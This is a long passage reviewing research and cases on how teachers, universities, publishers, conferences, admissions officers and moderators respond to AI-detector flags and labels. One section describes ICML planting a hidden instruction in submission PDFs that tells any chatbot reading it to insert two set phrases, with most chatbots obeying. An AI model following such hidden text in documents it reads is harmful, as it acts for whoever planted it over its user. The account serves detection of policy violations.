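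On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5). Megalokonomou told Dolan that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. But some of the intervals for these groups and their counterparts overlap, so a school would be unwise to choose its reviewers on that basis.

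This evidence concerns marks, and none of the teachers saw an AI-origin flag or had to decide whether a student had cheated. But a false flag resembles a harsh mark in that both are machine errors that hurt the student, and a missed AI essay resembles a lenient mark. If the same pattern held for flags, teachers would let a detector's false accusation stand more often than one made by a colleague.

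There are good reasons to doubt that the grading result fully applies to AI-origin flags. Leaving a 5 in place takes no effort, while acting on a flag means confronting somebody. Most judges in the lie-detection experiment avoided accusing anyone, even when the algorithm supported an accusation. A teacher can also compromise on a mark by giving 6 or 7. The checklist gave the teachers the right answer, which no detector report does. Goulas and colleagues note that the ambiguity and time pressure of real marking could increase reliance on the AI or prompt more independent judgement.

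The narrow finding that transfers best is that professional experience doesn't guarantee someone will correct an error, even one in plain view. The experiment doesn't show whether teachers give AI-origin flags too much weight or too little. The same researchers registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), on whether extra context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad, but it is also about grading.

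### Planted papers in a real marking round

Perkins, Roe and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Text in Higher Education*, tested markers who could see real AI-origin flags, though the test is now old. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, the researchers used it to write 22 assignments for business courses at a private university in Southeast Asia. They asked it for simpler language and a few grammatical errors to make the papers harder to detect. They submitted the papers under an invented student's name, and 15 members of staff marked them along with 963 real submissions.

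The markers could see Turnitin's AI percentage, then a new feature. They knew that their pile contained planted papers, but not which ones, so the test was only partly covert. The researchers had asked them to report any suspected AI writing through the university's normal misconduct process.

Turnitin gave 20 of the 22 papers (91%) a score above zero, but staff reported only 12 (55%). The paper's results for individual assignments, grouped here by score, are more complicated than the plain underreliance these totals suggest.

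| Turnitin score | Planted papers | Reported | Reported and recognised as planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–100% | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 30–48% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4–18% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the 91% figure, even a score of 4% counts as a flag. Turnitin now shows an asterisk instead of a number for scores that low, so only 15 of the papers would display a percentage today. Staff reported ten of those. The clearest cases of underreliance are three papers that scored 100%, 75% and 70%, which nobody reported. The debriefing revealed that their markers had thought them genuine. The paper that scored 100% got a mark of 70, and its marker praised its "good clear thinking".

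This university investigated reported papers before imposing any penalty. Investigators could interview the student, look at drafts, compare the paper with the student's earlier work and check the references. A score of 70% or more should therefore usually have been enough to justify a report.

The low scores may have caused the opposite error. Excluding the papers that markers recognised as planted, staff reported none of the five that scored below 20%. Perkins and colleagues suggest that markers may have dismissed low percentages as false positives or as an acceptable amount of AI use. If so, some of the 45% that went unreported were missed because markers trusted the low scores too much. But no group marked the papers without seeing scores, and markers might not have suspected the same papers anyway.

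Class size may also have mattered. In classes with ten or fewer real submissions, staff reported six of the seven planted papers, compared with six of 15 in larger classes, although Turnitin's scores averaged about 50% in both groups. All three papers that markers recognised as planted were in those small classes. One of these markers explained that the paper lacked personality and that each group had been given a particular company to write about, which was information the detector didn't have. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the idea that knowing the students helps markers more than rereading the prose.

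Markers without a detector appear to do worse at spotting AI work. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), all but one of the graders said they could not tell AI answers from students' answers, even after learning which were which. Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* (2024) reports that markers in a University of Reading test also failed to spot unedited ChatGPT answers. The subjects differed, and Perkins and colleagues had warned their markers about the planted papers, so the comparison can't show how much the Turnitin score contributed.

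The Perkins test measured how often staff missed AI writing, so it can't show how often they accused someone wrongly. Staff did report some real students during that marking round, partly because of their Turnitin scores, but the university kept the number and the outcomes confidential. The Cheat Sheet's *New Research*, a newsletter commentary, argues that false flags are unlikely to be ruining students' lives because staff let so many correctly flagged papers through. But staff reported eight of the 11 papers with high scores, and they might well have reported a human-written paper with the same score about as often.

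### What misconduct records can and can't show

University records cover far more students than these studies. In February 2026, Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector. The provost's office memo *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) told instructors that Turnitin had scanned 148,547 pieces of work in autumn 2024, and that almost 1,485 of the resulting flags were likely false.

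The figure of 1,485 flags is an estimate, calculated as 1% of everything scanned. The 1% is an assumption based on the rate that Davis attributes to Turnitin. Even on that assumption, the estimate is somewhat too high, because some of the scanned work was presumably AI-written. Davis doesn't report how many flags Turnitin raised or how many led an instructor to accuse anyone.

According to the memo, 33% of the hearing board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 also ended in a finding of "not responsible" because someone had submitted a detector's result with no other evidence. The university already banned using a detector's result as the only evidence. Its guidance, *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, also warned that detectors produce both false positives and false negatives, which limits their weight in a case.

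This is some of the best evidence that automation bias occurs in real misconduct cases, but it doesn't show how the bias worked. Instructors may have stopped looking once they saw the flag, or they may have looked for further evidence, found none, and gone ahead anyway. Either way, they gave the flag more weight than the university's rules allowed. The 33% is also a share of only the cases that reached a hearing board, so it excludes instructors who saw a flag but dropped the matter after checking the student's drafts, as well as those who quietly lowered a grade.

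Some staff objected to the cancellation for this reason. A post to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* described instructors who used the detector as a "checkpoint" to decide when to compare a submission with a student's earlier writing. The Senate agreed in its reply that faculty generally don't rely on the software alone. That can be true even if a third of the hearing board's AI cases rested only on the software's result, because careful instructors bring fewer weak cases.

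In *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, Australian Catholic University told staff that Turnitin's indicator could serve as an initial flag, but that every referral had to include other evidence. Some of the evidence it suggested, such as fabricated references or very short editing times, is independent of the detector. Other suggestions are weak. An "absence of typographical errors" could just mean that the student proofread. Repetitive writing could also be what triggered the flag, so a lecturer who cited it could satisfy the rule by counting the same evidence twice.

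*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for Australia's ABC, draws on internal documents and interviews with students to describe cases at Australian Catholic University (ACU). One paramedic student, whose essay Turnitin had scored as 84% AI, supplied dozens of pages in defence. The student asked for the additional evidence and got a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her, and in the meantime her transcript read "results withheld". ACU officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

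According to documents that Bergin describes, ACU recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The headline makes it easy to mistake these referrals for proven false accusations. ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, it immediately dismissed any case resting on Turnitin alone, and about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

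These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of referrals concerned AI, at most 10% of all referrals could have led to confirmed breaches of other kinds. AI accounted for about half of confirmed breaches, so confirmed AI breaches would also make up at most about 10% of referrals. That leaves more than half of all referrals neither confirmed nor dismissed. Either many cases ended in a lesser finding or remained open, or the 90% figure is wrong. ACU's category for minor misconduct, "poor academic practice", could account for some of these cases.

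Even a complete set of outcomes would not reveal the detector's error rate. A university that can't prove AI use may dismiss a case against a student who did use it, and an innocent student may accept a finding to avoid a long dispute. A flag can also be correct even if the student broke no rule. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* points out that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed. Known reversals therefore don't reliably set an upper or lower limit on false flags, but they can show how much weight staff gave to a flag when they accused the student.

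A lack of time can explain some of the gap between rules and practice. The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector and requires staff to consider additional evidence before they report a student. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the student union's magazine Farrago, an anonymous tutor says that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper investigation of authorship takes about two hours. The tutor also describes months-long backlogs and pressure to refer fewer cases. These pressures could lead a marker to pass on a flag unchecked or to ignore it.

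One Melbourne student told Farrago about waiting four months for an allegation based on a score above 50% and inconsistent referencing. The hearing lasted about five minutes and consisted of a single question, whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The student was thus asked to explain the software's output rather than the essay. The student recalled being told at the same meeting that the technology was unreliable. The university dropped the allegation a week later. One anonymous account can't establish how common this is.

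### Dropping or keeping a detector

Universities' decisions to buy detectors are weak evidence of how staff use them. In July 2023, THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates for 65M Papers Illustrate Pervasiveness in Student Work* (2023) relayed a statement by Turnitin's chief product officer that almost 98% of client institutions had enabled the AI detector. Alvarado (2024), in *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability*, explains to staff at San Francisco State University that Turnitin had switched the feature on for every customer during a free trial. Much of the 98% may therefore have been institutions that left the default setting unchanged, not ones that endorsed the detector.

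San Francisco State lost access to Turnitin's AI detector in June 2024, when the trial ended and Turnitin began charging extra. Other parts of the California State University system evidently considered it worth buying, since the system paid an additional $163,000 for AI detection in 2025 (Local News Matters, 2025). Almost three-quarters of California's community colleges use Turnitin (Undark, 2025), but that figure includes use of its plagiarism software and doesn't measure how many staff look at AI scores.

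Universities that dropped Turnitin's AI detector gave a mix of reasons. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) lists budget, privacy, equity and doubts about the software's effectiveness. Washington State cited false positives and student distress, but its Faculty Senate attributed the mid-semester timing to the subscription's renewal date. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on unreliability and on bias against students whose first language is not English. The unreliability studies it cites date from 2023 and 2024, before tests in which the best commercial detectors produced very few false positives. Those newer tests didn't include Turnitin, so Waterloo's caution may still have been justified, but its decision isn't evidence about detectors in general.

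Schools can have equally mixed motives for keeping a detector. Broward County's school district told NPR that it provides Turnitin partly to help teachers authenticate work for the International Baccalaureate and Cambridge programmes. Both programmes told NPR that schools don't have to use AI detection for this.

Cancelling a contract doesn't necessarily stop staff from using detectors. Prince George's County, the Maryland district where a teacher lowered a student's grade over a detector score of 30.76%, doesn't pay for detection software and advises teachers not to rely on it. The teacher found a detector independently. The student's mother says the teacher later accepted that the student had not used AI.

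Suspicion also continues without flags. Australian Catholic University's *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) announced that staff would lose access to AI percentages from 17 March 2025, but also invited them to a webinar on methods for detecting AI. Months later, Bergin found ACU students still complaining online about accusations, including one apparently accused of using AI to write a patient's heart rate. People make false accusations too. In the Washington State memo, Davis cites research in which even expert readers wrongly identified 4% or more of human texts as AI. Comparing referrals and dismissals before and after a university switched off its detector would help show how much the flags had added.

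### What teachers report

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, polled a representative sample of American teachers of grades 6 to 12. NPR reports that more than 40% had used an AI detector in 2024–25. The figure includes both teachers who tried a detector once and those who scan every essay. It shows that detectors are common in schools, but it doesn't show what teachers do after a flag.

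Vital, Balahadia and colleagues (2025), in *Teachers' Perspectives on the Use of AI Detection Tools*, asked 213 teachers in the Philippines how much they trusted AI detectors. On a five-point scale, the teachers averaged 3.62 for trust in a detector to identify AI writing and 3.23 for confidence in using one for academic decisions. But 58.7% had never used a detector or been trained in one, which means many of the answers were based on the reputation of detectors rather than experience with them.

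Teachers who trusted detectors more also tended to consider them fairer and more effective (a correlation of 0.70). Vital and colleagues conclude that trust shapes teachers' decisions, but the survey recorded only opinions and gave no teacher a flag to act on. More usefully, teachers said they were fairly likely to use a detector when they already suspected a student (an average of 3.76). In that situation, a teacher can easily count one stylistic cue twice.

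A much smaller survey by Chowdhury and Khan (2026), in *Evaluation in the Age of AI*, suggests less trust in detectors. Of the 20 university staff and students they asked in North America and Bangladesh, fifteen reported that their institution relied heavily on detectors, but only four had high confidence in them. The sample is too small to represent universities on two continents, and surveys of trust are poor guides to behaviour. In written comments, some staff described spending hours gathering circumstantial evidence to support a flag they considered unreliable. Looking only for evidence that supports a flag can harm an innocent student as much as not looking at all.

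### Conversations and admissions

Some schools use a score to open a conversation instead of a disciplinary case. Sherri Wilson, Broward's director of innovative learning, told NPR that Turnitin helps with "conversation and feedback, not grading" and that teachers have the final say on whether the work is a student's own. Wilson was describing the district's intent, and the experience of Prince George's County suggests that Broward's 230,000 students may not see it used that way.

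Shaker Heights, near Cleveland, pays GPTZero about $5,600 a year for licences for 27 teachers. John Grady, a teacher there, checks the revision history when an essay gets a high score, then asks the student about it. He estimated to NPR that students admit to using AI "the bulk of the time, like 75%, if it was AI." Those who admit it have to rewrite the essay for less credit.

Grady estimated the 75% from memory, and "if it was AI" may mean he was thinking only of students who had used it. He also questions students only after a thin revision history has added to his suspicion, so the figure can't show how often GPTZero's flags alone are right.

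An admission rate would be hard to interpret even with careful records, because the same rate can result from different numbers of students using AI. Suppose a teacher questions 100 students in each of two hypothetical classes. In the first, 95 used AI, 75 of them admit it, and the five innocent students deny it. In the second, 65 used AI and all of them admit it, but ten of the 35 innocent students also say they used it because rewriting an essay is easier than arguing. The admission rate is 75% in both classes.

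The pressure to give in can be considerable. The paramedic student at ACU told Bergin that, faced with the cost of repeating a unit, "you just do what they want." The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey of only 22 students who had gone through a formal investigation, and the survey didn't test whether any of them had confessed falsely. A chat with a teacher like Grady is far less frightening than a hearing, but a gentle process can also produce false admissions, because an innocent student gains less by disputing a lighter penalty.

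Students who say they used AI may also mean different things. Zi Shi, a Shaker Heights student whose first language is Mandarin, told NPR that GPTZero had flagged an assignment he wrote himself and cleaned up with Grammarly. His teacher thought Grammarly might have triggered the flag. A student in his position could honestly say he used AI without meaning that a chatbot wrote the essay. Teachers would learn more by asking what the student used and for which sentences, and a record of those answers would be better evidence than a count of confessions.

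Flags also change how students write. Ailsa Ostovitz, the Maryland student with the 30.76% score, now runs every assignment through several detectors before handing it in and rewrites any sentence they mark. She says the writing is her own and that this adds about half an hour to each assignment. A student who had used a chatbot could do the same, and the teacher would see a low score in both cases.

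## Evidence from editors, admissions readers and content moderators

An editor who doubts a manuscript can decline it without the kind of procedure a university has to follow when it suspects a student. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, says in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." His magazine received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when the number of AI-written stories forced him to stop accepting new work for a while. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some of them could help overwhelmed editors who check the results.

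Rejecting a story without mentioning the AI flag protects the writer's reputation, but it also leaves the writer with no accusation to dispute. An editor who rejects a human-written story because of a false flag will therefore probably never learn of the mistake.

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, learned of her flag when a prospective client emailed her that several detectors had marked her writing sample as machine-made. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself. The client hired someone else but told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. The flag may have influenced the client even if that explanation is sincere, because in the experiment with real and synthetic faces, people's stated trust in a detector didn't significantly predict how often they followed it. A small influence is enough to decide between two good candidates. McGraw now avoids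 em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping that the inconsistency will look human.

### Book deals

In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, and stopped selling it in Britain. *AI写作指控席卷出版业*, a WIRED story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that Pangram had estimated that about 78% of the text was AI-generated. The author, Mia Ballard, denies writing with AI but says that an editor used it while revising an earlier, self-published version. If that is true, the flag was correct, but anyone who took it as proof that Ballard had used a chatbot was mistaken.

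In a second case, in November, the agent Sara O'Keefe was selling *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, when a British publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram and raised suspicions of AI use. The publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House (Friedman, 2026, *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*). O'Keefe withdrew the book in a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack. O'Keefe wrote that she had learned of the concerns at nine that morning. She had asked the author about AI before signing her, and the author had since shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of notes on character and plot, but O'Keefe still saw "a significant question-mark over the novel".

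Schmidt adds that two other detectors had not flagged it. According to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a news item from a company that sells writing software, the deals now being unwound include a two-book contract with the German publisher Ullstein. The author denies using AI and is taking legal advice.

The letter went out the same day, which left little time to compare eleven drafts of a novel. That looks like automation bias, but O'Keefe could also have believed the author and withdrawn because she thought she couldn't sell the manuscript. Publishers who hear about a flag may refuse a book even if the flag is wrong.

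Friedman argues that drafts reveal very little about whether a writer used AI. Many writers who use AI give it their notes and a stalled manuscript, then ask it to repair a plot hole or fix the pacing, and each round produces another draft. The earlier example of a flagged essay assumed that honest writers were ten times as likely as AI users to have a full edit history. If AI users also collect drafts, that ratio falls towards one and the drafts barely change the odds. Software that records the writing process has a similar weakness. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told WIRED that a writer can type out AI text word by word while the software runs.

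But drafts are worth more as evidence than "little to nothing". Friedman also describes the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, whose Canadian publisher, Boréal, dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of his novel. If AI traces in early drafts count against a writer, their absence must count at least slightly in the writer's favour. The number of drafts matters less than how the flagged passages developed. A paragraph that grew from a clumsy sentence over four versions is better evidence of human work than one that appeared complete overnight. Pangram marks the passages it classifies as AI-written, so an editor would know which ones to trace through the drafts.

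In a third case, the agents gave a reason other than a detector score. *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (KERA News, 2026) reports that Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Dallas, lost the deal after an editor accused him of writing portions of his crime novel with AI. His agents had questioned him about AI before selling the book. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), the agent Marc Gerald said that they could no longer substantiate what they had been told, and the agency indicated that Falade's account had changed in some respects. Falade says the story and voice are his own, and cites time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. Relying on a changed account isn't automation bias, because that evidence doesn't come from a detector, though a frightened first-time author might also change an account for innocent reasons.

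Neither Falade nor O'Connor Mertens had anywhere to appeal. The Commonwealth Foundation's reviewers, by contrast, spent a month on interviews and drafts before upholding the prize that Granta's readers had questioned.

### A conference that rejected papers by score

Academic conferences have published their procedures in more detail. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track's 2026 rules let authors use AI on the text only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) explains how the chairs enforced the limit on 969 submissions.

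The chairs began with Pangram, which cuts a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI text. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags. The chairs were surprised that 28.2% of the papers scored 100%. They then scored 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, and none reached 50%.

A few AI sentences might be enough to trigger a flag on a long window, so the chairs ran Pangram again with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share with perfect scores fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. (*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) understates the drop by comparing the 12.7% with the 28.2%.) The same software thus scored the same papers very differently depending on the window length, a setting that most people who receive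 a score never see.

The chairs also had a chatbot edit ten human-written passages in ways the rules allowed, and Pangram flagged none of them. Ten passages are too few to be reassuring, especially since Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged most of the older abstracts they had polished with AI.

The chairs then applied these rules to the scores from the shorter windows.

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
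|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected, normally no appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | Rejected, normally no appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected, normally no appeal | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None of the above | Rejected unless the authors could show they had complied | 123 |

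The chairs describe checking authors' declarations and submission patterns, and testing the detector on similar material before relying on it. They do not describe reading each paper before rejecting it. Most editors do far less testing, and following a tested rule can be a reasonable strategy even if it gets some cases wrong.

The conditions are weaker than the testing. A second rejected paper by the same author counts as extra evidence, but if one person's style misleads Pangram once, it may do so again. That is double counting written into a rule. The third row is harsher still on anyone with a false score. An author who used no AI, truthfully said so and scored 60% would lose the paper, while one who declared some AI use and scored 60% would go on to review. About 300 papers scored between 50% and 80% without being rejected. (ICLR, another machine-learning conference, similarly announced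 that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use.)

Treating a denial as incriminating makes sense only if false scores of 50% almost never happen. The 159 older papers alone are consistent with a rate of up to about 2%. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly classed about 3% of AI-polished peer reviews as fully AI-generated, and most of those reviews fitted in a single window. A paper usually has the same authors and style throughout, so an error in one window makes errors in the others more likely. If the errors were independent, a merely polished paper would practically never have half its windows flagged.

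The chairs gave authors until 15 June 2026 to send version histories for the 123 borderline papers. Authors had to identify one version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper, and show that AI had added no new substance. An author who had used no AI would have had no second version to identify, though the chairs said they might consider other evidence. The chairs published their statement before the deadline, so it doesn't include outcomes.

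### A conference that checked every flag by hand

In 2026, some peer reviewers at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used AI after agreeing not to. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the conference caught them with an instruction hidden in the PDF of each submission, rather than with a general text detector. A chatbot could see the instruction but a person reading the page could not, and it told the chatbot to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion.

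A person then checked every flagged review to make sure the reviewer had not just noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. The conference confirmed the flags on 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers.

Checking by hand worked here because the flag was easy to check. Anyone can see whether two odd phrases appear in a review and whether the reviewer was quoting them. A person who checks a Pangram score by rereading the prose has nothing comparable to look for. The chairs don't report how many flags the human check overturned, so its benefit is hard to judge. The method also misses many AI-written reviews, because reviewers can rewrite the chatbot's text or find the instruction. Chatbots sometimes ignored the instruction too, although most of those the organisers tested followed it more than 80% of the time. The absence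 of the phrases is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the review.

### Suspicion without a flag

Admissions staff at an American public policy school had no AI detector but still suspected that applicants were using AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025. In the latest year, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written with high confidence, although the school prohibited AI.

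Before ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of applicants had an essay that GPTZero flagged as AI, and the researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants or people who had taken English tests more often than others. This is some of the best evidence so far that a leading detector need not penalise second-language writers. The researchers also found that leftover essay questions, headers and formatting caused easily avoided errors. Removing this text changed GPTZero's label on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A reviewer who pastes in a whole document, including the assignment question, could cause a flag this way.

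Five admissions officers then read up to 100 of the essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written, without seeing the detector's output. They rated each essay's quality and placed it on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Across random pairs of one AI-classed and one human-classed essay, the AI-classed essay had the higher suspicion rating about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74, somewhat worse than the imaginary reader with a d′ of 1. When officers leaned towards AI, GPTZero agreed 68% of the time. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. These figures measure only agreement with GPTZero, since nobody knows for certain who wrote the essays.

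Officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected. After the researchers adjusted for an automated measure of quality, GPTZero's verdict and the applicant's background, each step up the six-point suspicion scale was associated with a rating about 0.11 points lower on the six-point quality scale, or roughly half a point across the full range of suspicion. GPTZero's verdict made no detectable difference once suspicion was accounted for, so the low ratings followed officers' beliefs rather than the software's findings.

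Officers gave both ratings after reading each essay, so suspecting a chatbot may have made an essay seem dull, or a dull essay may have made them suspect a chatbot. Real admissions decisions fit either explanation. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants, or 2.6 points after adjusting for essay quality. The school had no process for investigating AI use, so applicants whose own writing sounded like a chatbot's could face the same reduced chance without learning that anyone had suspected them.

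### How a label changes the reading

An experiment with false labels can separate the two directions. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed online workers pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by AI, and asked which was better. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels the researchers had secretly swapped. The table gives the share who preferred the text a person had actually written.

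| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased encyclopedia text | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive writing | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

People had little preference between unlabelled texts and could barely tell the AI text from the human text, but when they saw labels, they favoured whichever text was labelled "Human Generated". The abstract gives the effect of correct labels as "over 30%", which is a relative increase; the shift was about 15 or 16 percentage points. Swapping the labels shifted preferences by 32 to 37 points compared with correct labels. Because the labels always came in pairs, the experiment can't show whether they made people think less of the "AI" text or more of the "human" text.

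*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) reports a weaker effect. Its 1,641 participants read human-written news, travel tips, health posts and jokes, each labelled as the work of a person, a person with AI help, or an AI. The AI labels made them less satisfied and lowered their opinion of the creator's effort and qualifications, but didn't change their ratings of originality, trustworthiness or presentation. When participants chose between versions, the labels had only a marginal effect, and only on health posts. The weaker effect therefore can't be due only to rating texts one at a time, though that may give a label less influence than a choice between two near-equal texts.

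The two studies suggest that a flag affects quality judgements most when the decision is close, as it often is between two competent stories or applicants. An editor who sees a score first may find the prose flat, then treat that impression as independent support for the score. But none of the participants was an editor, and they saw labels stated as fact, which may influence people more than a score such as "76% AI".

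### Wikipedia's flags

The most convincing evidence on how flags change content moderators' decisions comes from Wikipedia, where the flags mark edits likely to damage an article, not edits made by AI. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied these flags in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

A machine-learning system called ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. An optional feature turns those scores into coloured flags on the lists where volunteers watch for new edits. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The cut-offs are arbitrary, so edits that score just above and just below one are nearly identical in quality, but only those above it get the flag. The researchers compared edits within 0.03 of each cut-off and counted how many someone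 else reverted within 48 hours. Reverts rise gradually with the score, and after allowing for that, the researchers could attribute a sudden jump at the cut-off to the flag. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

The table gives estimated revert rates on either side of the cut-offs. Those for all editors are midpoints of the ranges in the paper.

| Flag | Whose edits | Just below the cut-off | Just above it |
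|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | All | 5.7% | 17.3% |
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange | All | 25.1% | 47.4% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Red | All | 72.8% | 80.3% |

An orange flag nearly doubled the chance that somebody would undo an edit, and a yellow flag tripled it. Only volunteers who had switched the feature on saw the flags, so the effect on them was presumably larger. The result for red flags is less reliable because bots on some editions automatically undo edits at that cut-off.

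These jumps could come from automation bias, with volunteers undoing edits because of the colour. Or the flag may have led volunteers to open edits that they would have undone anyway had they looked. To distinguish the two, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the share of reverts that a third person later reversed. That share should have risen if volunteers were undoing good edits because of the flag. For unregistered editors, it fell slightly, from 3.1% to 2.8% at the orange cut-off and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the red one. For registered editors without a profile page, it didn't detectably change.

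This favours the attention explanation, though the measure is rough. It depends on someone noticing a bad revert and caring enough to reverse it, and that person may see the same flag and hesitate.

The orange result is also a rare measure of the effect of a missing flag. If most reverts just above the cut-off were justified, then for every 100 edits just below it, volunteers left about 22 in place that they would have removed if the colour had appeared. Those are omission errors, whether the volunteers took the missing flag as reassurance or spent their time elsewhere.

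Flags had more effect on registered editors than on unregistered ones at the yellow and orange cut-offs. Volunteers normally give registered editors the benefit of the doubt, and a yellow-flagged edit by a registered editor was about as likely to be reverted as an unflagged edit by an unregistered one. The orange flag almost eliminated the difference between the two groups. Among registered editors, however, the yellow flag had more effect on newcomers, raising the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a profile page and only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one. The Wikipedia results support two possible effects of a detector that scans every submission. It might make an editor look twice at a trusted contributor, or it might merely confirm doubts about an unknown one.

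Detectors also turn a score into a flag at an arbitrary cut-off, so a platform with good logs could repeat this study for AI-origin flags. Direct evidence on how moderators treat such flags is still thin and comes largely from disputes. The best-known dispute took place at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022. Its volunteer moderators removed suspect posts and suspended the people who posted them. In late May 2023, the company told moderators to stop in nearly all cases, arguing that detectors and the moderators' own judgement were catching too many genuine contributors. Many moderators went on strike in June, replying that they had used detectors as one clue among several. The strike ended in August after the two sides negotiated new rules on what evidence moderators could act on. Establishing whether moderators had penalised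 too many genuine contributors would have required a set of posts of known authorship. The detectors also dated from early 2023, so even a clear answer would be of little use in judging the best current ones.

### Labels and provenance records

Picture editors and moderators also see flags based on a file's history instead of its content. People can misread these flags even when the underlying record is accurate. In a 2023 experiment, Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with provenance records attached. The records often made people doubt deceptive images, especially when they showed that someone had combined several pictures. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest images, because they confused the state of the record with the truth of the picture. An editor who rejects a news photograph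 because its signature is broken would be making the same mistake, since an ordinary export from the wrong program can break a signature.

People may also draw conclusions from a missing label. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this in 2020 with fact-checking warnings on headlines. Participants who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than did participants who saw no warnings. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. In a second experiment, about which headlines people would share, the effect disappeared when some true headlines were marked as verified, because participants no longer had reason to take a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story.

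Moderators can reasonably conclude that an unlabelled image is human-made only if labels cover most AI images. If AI made 300 of 1,000 pictures and labels appear only on 60 of those, 240 of the 940 unlabelled pictures are still AI-made. A missing label should then lower a moderator's estimate of the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 30% to about 26%.

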